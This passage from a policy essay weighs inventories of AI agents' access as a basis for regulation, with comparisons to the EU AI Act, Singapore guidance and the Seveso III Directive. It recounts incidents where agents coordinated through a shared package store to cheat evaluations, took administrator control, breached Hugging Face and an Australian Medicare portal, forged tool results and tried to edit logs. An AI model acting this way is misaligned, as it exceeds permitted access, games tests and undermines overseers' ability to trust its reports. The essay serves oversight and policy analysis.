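Stein expects correlated failures because a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. He mentions possible "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once. But he says such large-scale risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised.

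The best evidence since then comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. After one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. A single internal model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5%.

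The message board began in May with access the agents were permitted to use. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had given its agents a shared login to an internal store of software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw. A list for any one agent would have contained a harmless line about installing software, while a graph of all the agents would have shown that each could write to a place the others could read.

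In early July, the volume of agent activity also crashed the package store. Some of the agents had already broken into the store, so the crash is an imperfect example of harmless actions adding up to harm.

The incident shows how fast a behaviour can spread among copies of one model when they can communicate. It is weaker evidence that agents at unconnected companies would fail together, because the OpenAI agents shared a store and had similar problems to solve. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Unless their operators gave them these, agents at 10,000 different shops would have no shared store and no shared reason to look for one.

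Each agent's directness rating may be correct, but assessing agents one at a time misses effects like these, which have to be counted across agents. A website can limit its total traffic, for example, and Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few language models.

### Access gained while the agent runs

An inventory can also become false without anybody changing a setting. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data did so with a token it had found in an unrelated file. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the isolation had never worked. In OpenAI's case, the isolation existed and the agents got through it, by exploiting flaws in the package store's software that nobody had known about. The table compares what OpenAI intended its agents to reach with what they actually reached:

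| | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet** | No access | Access to the public internet |
| **Package store** | Installing software | Administrator control |
| **Other agents** | No contact between separate tasks | Shared messages, files and credentials |
| **Credentials** | A shared login to the package store | Also logins that outsiders had left exposed online, and credentials from Hugging Face's live systems |
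| **Hugging Face** | No access | Ability to run code on 41 server workers, and copies of four private code repositories |

Unlike the chatbot that persuades a donor, these agents acted on other companies' computers with no human in between, so directness was the right thing to measure. But an inventory of their intended access would have understated it, because the list would have left out whatever they could reach only by getting past the barriers.

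Taking away a tool that an agent's task still requires may even encourage the agent to look for other access. OpenAI found that its models probed their environment especially often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. The agent obtained administrator rights over its machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. Removing permissions that an agent doesn't need carries no such risk. An operator who removes one that the task does need should also change the task or let the agent report that it can't finish.

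How long an agent can work also matters. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget and the same tools. A budget is easy to record, and an inventory should include it for agents that run for hours.

The second incident began in June 2026, when OpenAI gave an internal agent the much more ordinary job of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to OpenAI's notification, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a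 list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The incident is important for an assessor because the agent needed no account or password. An inventory might have listed its web access as "read public pages", which Stein would classify as perception. On this portal, the same access let the agent write to a government server. Whether an agent can only read a website depends on how well the owner has secured it, which the agent's operator usually can't check.

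Agents can also write new tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Those figures mostly describe developers who use coding agents, so they don't show how often an agent writes its own tools during a task. If an assessor has rated code execution properly, that rating already covers any tool the agent writes with it. The list becomes wrong when the agent passes the tool to other agents that lacked the access or the skill, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

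### Do frequent checks close the gap?

One reply is that operators should update the inventory often and monitor the agent between updates. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the July incident and recommends using AI agents to test security guarantees continuously.

More frequent inventories would have revealed part of what happened. Around 26 June, one of OpenAI's agents created a permanent, unauthorised account for itself in the package store. Responders found it on 5 July, after the store had crashed. Software that compared each day's account list with the previous day's would have found it more than a week earlier.

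Even a daily inventory would miss new access for 12 hours on average, if the agent gains it at a random moment. The agents in July took four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Some access also leaves no trace in the operator's own systems. If OpenAI had repeated its agent's inventory the day after the Medicare breach, the list would have shown the same web access as before, because the flaw was on the Australian server. OpenAI could have found the breach only by examining a record of the agent's behaviour there.

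Monitoring does record behaviour, but somebody has to recognise a warning and act on it. OpenAI had several chances before the attack on Hugging Face:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw cases of prohibited internet access.
- **27 June:** a security alert led responders to the evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
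- **5 July:** responders found that agents had administrator control of the package store. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed the flaws it knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already caught the intruder. Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

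The Medicare breach took longer to come to light. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of runs. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days after that. The government had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its investigation would examine why. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia now plans to make AI companies report such incidents. A reporting duty could shorten the 29-day delay in notifying the government, but the 54-day delay before it depends on how quickly a company notices what its agents have done.

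Software that reviews each action before it takes effect could avoid these delays. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and instructions.

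These results are encouraging for customers, whose agents normally run with such protections. But a test on a known incident doesn't show how often the reviewer would miss a new kind of attack or block legitimate work. The results also come from OpenAI itself, and Greenblatt notes that the agreement for the METR and Redwood investigation excluded evaluating how well safeguards work.

A reviewer also needs records that the agent can't alter. METR and Redwood found deliberately falsified tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied. All of these were tests that a reader could easily spot. They found no case of agents changing the original logs, though agents had tried to by editing other logs they could reach.

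Any barrier may fail, so an assessor could also list in the inventory what lies behind each one. For OpenAI's evaluation, one entry might have been "package store: if compromised, leads to the public internet". OpenAI could have written it six weeks before the July attack, because agents had already reached the internet through the store by 26 May.

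## Can a legal duty rest on an inventory?

Lawmakers could require companies to keep an inventory and attach further duties to what it contains. For example, a shop could be required to test its agent if the agent can pay out €100,000 a day, but not if it only reads orders. Current rules in the EU, and guidance in Singapore and the United States, deal with agents' tools or identities, but none sets a level of access above which further duties apply.

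### How current rules treat tools

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. Agents have no category of their own, but the European Commission considers both sets of rules broad enough to cover them.

The Act includes a model's tools among the criteria for placing extra duties on its provider. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training used more than a set amount of computing power. The European Commission can also designate other models individually. *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria for that decision, including the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Annex XIII sets out the criteria in full. The Commission writes that tool use can be decisive, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

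The tools criterion is one factor in an overall judgement, and it is hard to apply because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of tools. The same model might run the refund agent at one company and a chatbot without tools at another. The criterion makes more sense when applied to tools the provider supplies with the model, such as a browser, or to the model's general skill at using tools. The Commission would not learn from either that a particular shop had set a €200 limit on refunds.

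Providers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the Commission, the chapter's risk management provisions cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its agentic use. Agentic use depends on affordances such as tools and the amount of human oversight, so these providers have to consider access that their customers will grant later.

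For AI systems, the Act's heaviest duties depend on the area of use, such as employment or law enforcement. A program that screens job applications can therefore be high-risk even if it can only read them. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, however much it can pay out, although the shop would have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

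*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that, even for high-risk systems, the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and oversight and leaves the technical design to companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) nevertheless concludes that a provider's foundational task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Its reason is that different actions trigger different laws, so a company that doesn't know what its agent does can't know which laws it has to follow. The refund agent, for instance, reads customers' emails and so falls under data-protection law whether or not the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

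Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers access in more detail. It separates an agent's "action-space", which its tools and permissions determine, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. Under the framework, access to sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and irreversible actions increase the estimated impact, while autonomy and complex tasks increase the estimated likelihood. Access to external systems increases both estimates, because an agent can leak data to an outside system or overload it, and an attacker can use the same connection to manipulate the agent.

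IMDA recommends that organisations issue and track every agent's identity and permissions in one central system, which would amount to much of an inventory. It also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If an outside company supplies the agent, the organisation should ask for logs of tool calls and keys with a limited scope, or consider using the agent for less sensitive work. All of this is advice, so an organisation in Singapore that ignored it would not be breaching the framework.

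In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) likewise aims at voluntary guidelines. NIST launched it in February, with research into how agents prove their identity, and asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the concept paper says that companies did not design their audit systems for agents that delegate work to one another. One of the gaps it names is non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action. An inventory law would need standards of this kind, since an entry that names an agent is of little use if nobody can tell the agent apart from the employee whose login it uses.

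### Who knows what an agent can reach?

A law also has to put the duty on somebody who has the facts. The AI Act divides obligations among the companies that provide models, the companies that build systems on them and the organisations that deploy those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of them knows. For the refund agent, the knowledge might be spread like this:

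| Company | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Descriptions of the tools, and the model's requests to use them | What the payment key permits beyond the described tool |
| **Company that built the agent** | Default tools and approval settings | Which accounts each shop connects |
| **Payment provider** | The key's permissions and refund limit | The email that led to a refund |
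| **Shop** | Its own accounts, limits and warehouse program | How the provider trained and tested the model |

Only the shop can put together the whole inventory, so a duty to keep it fits best there. If the law placed that duty on the model provider, the provider would have to question all its customers or monitor them much more closely. But the shop can't write an accurate entry for a tool that its supplier has described badly, so suppliers would need a matching duty to document what their tools do.

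Evidence about a single action may be just as scattered. If the refund agent writes a note and the warehouse program ships a replacement, the agent's log, the warehouse log and the courier's records each contain part of what happened. An investigator would have to combine all three to find out who authorised the shipment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that existing audit rules, including those for health data and card payments, assume one application and one transaction.

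### How the Seveso III Directive adds up hazards

For decades, industrial safety law has used inventories to trigger duties. The European Union's Seveso III Directive (*Directive 2012/18/EU*, 2012) applies to sites that hold dangerous substances, so a site can have duties because of what it stores, even if it has never had an accident.

Each substance has a lower and an upper threshold in tonnes. A site that reaches the lower threshold for any substance is a lower-tier establishment. One that reaches the upper threshold is an upper-tier establishment, with heavier duties such as writing a safety report. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity (q) by the threshold for that substance (Q) and adds up the results:

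q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

The directive applies if the total is 1 or more. Suppose a site stores 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, both of which are toxic to inhale:

| Substance | Stored | Lower threshold | Fraction of lower | Upper threshold | Fraction of upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chlorine** | 6 t | 10 t | 0.60 | 25 t | 0.24 |
| **Ammonia** | 25 t | 50 t | 0.50 | 200 t | 0.125 |
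| **Total** | | | 1.10 | | 0.365 |

The site is lower-tier, although it holds too little of either substance to qualify on one alone. If it cut its chlorine to 4 tonnes, the lower-tier total would be 0.9 and the directive would no longer apply.

The operator must count the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, and calculate separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards. A tank of petrol counts toward the physical hazard total because petrol burns, but not toward the total for toxic substances.

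An operator can leave out a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of the threshold (200 kg for chlorine at the lower tier) and the substance is kept where it couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The same chemical can have very different thresholds. Ammonium nitrate has four lower thresholds, depending on its composition and how it behaves in standard tests. They range from 10 tonnes for material that fails to meet its specifications to 5,000 tonnes for certain mixed fertilisers.

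### Could a law add up permissions?

Suppose lawmakers copied the formula and set thresholds of €200,000 a day for payments and 10,000 a day for emails. The refund agent's payments would contribute 100,000/200,000, or 0.5. Its email tool has no limit, so the formula gives no finite number. It would be simplest to treat any unlimited permission as over the threshold. The shop would then have a reason to set a limit, and a limit of 1,000 emails a day would reduce its total to 0.6.

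Other entries have no obvious unit. Lawmakers could count the customer records an agent can read, but a record of a mug purchase is much less sensitive than a record of medical treatment. The value of an order note depends on what the warehouse program does with it.

The €200,000 threshold is invented, even though payments do have a unit. The Seveso thresholds are also round numbers that involve judgement, but laboratory tests measure how toxic or explosive a substance is, and the result is much the same at every site. The expected harm from a payment permission varies much more between agents, and nobody has yet collected the incident data that would link levels of access to losses. Lawmakers could still choose a figure, but they couldn't say how much harm it would prevent.

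Adding also works poorly for permissions. A sum is a reasonable approximation for chlorine and ammonia because each makes a toxic release worse. But suppose the law assigned the refund agent 0.2 for reading orders, 0.1 for reading outside email and 0.3 for sending email. The total of 0.6 would be below the threshold, although together these permissions could let a stranger extract other customers' data. A sum can also be too high. It would count the same money twice if the agent could issue refunds through both a payment key and a browser under one shared limit of €100,000 a day.

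A company could get below a threshold by splitting one agent into several. Five refund agents with limits of €20,000 a day would score 0.1 each for payments, but the shop could still lose €100,000 a day. Banning this would be a mistake, because IMDA recommends using several narrow agents rather than one all-powerful agent. The law would have to count together all of an operator's agents that can affect the same systems. The European Union dealt with a similar problem by defining "neighbouring establishments", which are sites close enough together to increase the risk or consequences of a major accident.

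Lawmakers could use parts of the Seveso system without its summation rule. They could set a separate threshold for each kind of access that has a clear unit, starting with payments. They could exempt trivial permissions on the same condition that applies to small quantities of chemicals. The exemption wouldn't cover the refund agent's order notes, which look trivial but can cause shipments elsewhere in the company. A regulator could provisionally treat a new kind of tool like the most similar existing kind, as the directive does for dangerous substances that its classification system doesn't cover.

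### Auditing every expansion of access

A law could avoid absolute thresholds by basing duties on changes. Sharkey and colleagues propose an audit of any decision to expand an AI system's affordances. Such decisions include adding tools and interfaces, weakening guardrails, and distributing the system more widely so that more people or outside systems interact with it. The audit would consist of a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. Its depth would increase with the system's access and absolute capabilities, so a stronger model would need a more thorough audit for the same new tool.

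For the refund agent, the rule might work as follows:

| Proposed change | What could change | Audit? |
|---|---|---|
| **A tool that takes a parcel number and returns its status** | The agent gains one narrow source of information | Brief check of the tool |
| **Refund limit raised from €200 to €500** | The ceiling rises to €250,000 a day | Yes |
| **A browser logged in as an employee** | The agent may be able to change salaries | Yes, in depth |
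| **The same agent also serves a partner shop's customers** | Many more people can influence it | Yes |
| **A more capable model with the same tools** | The agent may find ways around its limits | Yes, because capabilities have increased |

The shop should compare each new inventory with the last audited one, not with last week's. Otherwise it could raise the refund limit by €10 a week and reach €720 after a year without any single change looking large enough to audit.

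Sharkey and colleagues were writing about extreme risks from the most advanced systems, rather than everyday tasks such as refunds. They also deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility. Their definition of an audit is a further problem for a legal duty. It is broad because they think it is too early, in many areas, to check AI systems against fixed standards. An auditor could tell the shop that a browser adds risk, but without a standard, a court would find it hard to decide whether the shop had been wrong to add the browser.

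Under a related EU rule, the Commission explains, a substantial modification to a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before putting the system on the market. A provider that adds a payment tool would have to work out whether the change is substantial. IMDA offers a simpler scheme in which changes to tools and models trigger a review. It suggests a light review for minor prompt edits, a full one for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate reassessment of risk for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

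GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, already expands access in stages. In October 2025 it gave its own employees two coding agents, but did not allow them to connect the agents to MCP servers or use them on critical systems. During that phase it built central logging and a way to connect to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack these controls. It is now extending the agents to developers in other agencies, and then to contractors. The programme is voluntary and GovTech has many technical staff, but it shows that an operator can hold back access until it has tested the relevant safeguards.

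### Letting the inventory choose the tests

An inventory gives little information about how likely a harm is, so a two-stage law would use it only to decide which behavioural tests an operator must run. The test results would determine whether the agent could keep its access.

Some companies sort their agents in a similar way. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD assigns agents to five levels of agency, based on factors that include their permissions and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those at the middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels get a review of the wider system, with testing where appropriate.

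A two-stage law might require the following of the refund agent:

| Inventory entry | Test due | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Refunds without approval, up to €100,000 a day** | Make false and repeated claims, and ask for more than €200 | Staff approve refunds, or the shop lowers the limits |
| **Outside email, customer data and sending to any address** | Hide instructions in emails and ask about other customers | The agent may only draft emails |
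| **Order notes that the warehouse program reads** | Have the agent write misleading notes in a test copy of the system | The warehouse program needs a person's approval or a daily cap |
| **No browser or code execution** | No test of whether the agent can break out of a container | Not applicable |

The email test could follow one that the consultancy Knovel Engineering ran on an internal agent at the Singapore property company City Developments Limited. Knovel's test covered four areas of the business and used seven accounts with different access rights. Testers logged in to restricted accounts and asked about areas those accounts weren't allowed to see, making their questions more indirect over several messages. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. At the shop, a tester could place an order as Anna and gradually try to find out what Ben had bought.

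The inventory can also determine how strict a test should be. Suppose a regulator accepts an expected loss of up to €100 a day if an agent uses its full limit. With a ceiling of €100,000 a day, the agent may send at most 1 refund in 1,000 to the wrong person. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a mistake. If the shop cut its ceiling to €10,000, the acceptable error rate would rise to 1 in 100 and 300 clean runs would be enough. At one minute of checking per run, the shop would save 45 hours of work. This would give operators a reason to remove access they don't need. A regulator worried about fraud would still want the agent tested against targeted attacks.

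The law needs to specify the consequences of failing a test. Sharkey and colleagues argue that testing for dangerous behaviour has little purpose without an enforceable plan for what happens next.

The main weakness of this design is that a mistake in the inventory can prevent the test that would have revealed it. If the shop doesn't know that its agent can run code, nobody will test what the agent does with that ability. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing a random sample of agents regardless of their inventories. A persuasive chatbot with no tools would also escape testing unless the law had another trigger. The law could use Sharkey and colleagues' idea of wider distribution and require tests once a chatbot reaches a certain number of users.

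### Would the duty cover too much, cost too much or go out of date?

Critics could object that general-purpose tools would put almost every agent in the testing stage. A trigger based on code execution alone would have caught eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored, and one that broad does little to identify the dangerous agents.

Lawmakers could answer this by making the trigger depend on the environment as well as the tool. Code execution in a sealed container might require only a check that the container is really sealed, while code execution on the shop's live server would require full testing. Ammonium nitrate gets different thresholds for much the same reason. Agents that need the open web would still trigger the duty, but their wide access is a good reason to test them. If too many agents still qualified, the regulator could start with those that also handle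 payments or sensitive data.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Fifty hours of checking before an agent may issue refunds could cost a small shop more than the agent saves. One reply is that most shops would buy an agent instead of building one. If 10,000 shops bought the same product, the supplier could test its standard configuration once instead of each shop spending 50 hours on it. Each shop would then test only what it had changed. The supplier's result would be less reliable for a shop with unusual customers or its own instructions, so shops would still need to check some real refunds.

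There is little evidence on what such sorting costs. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Replacing the old ticketing system took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. This suggests that risk assessment needn't make an agent uneconomic, but Dayos sells the platform it used, and the case study doesn't report how many mistakes the agent made. In the EU, the politics currently favour lighter duties. The Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act included extending simplified rules to another 8,250 companies.

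Lawmakers could let an operator declare the most access it expects to grant an agent and have the agent tested with all of it. This would address the remaining objection, which is that access changes too often for the law to keep up, and that companies would either stop improving their agents or stop reporting changes if every new tool required an audit. The shop might declare refunds of up to €500 and a browser that can open only the courier's website. It could then add or remove access within those limits without a new audit. Seveso operators have similar freedom, because they count the largest quantity likely to be present and don't have to recalculate for every delivery.

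A declared envelope doesn't cover model updates, which can change an agent's behaviour without changing its permissions. Maran and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. A law based on inventories would therefore also have to make providers announce model updates, so that operators know when to repeat their tests. It would need a separate duty to cover agents that obtain access outside the envelope on their own. The law could require the operator to suspend such an agent and report what it had accessed, but the operator could do so only after somebody had noticed the extra access.
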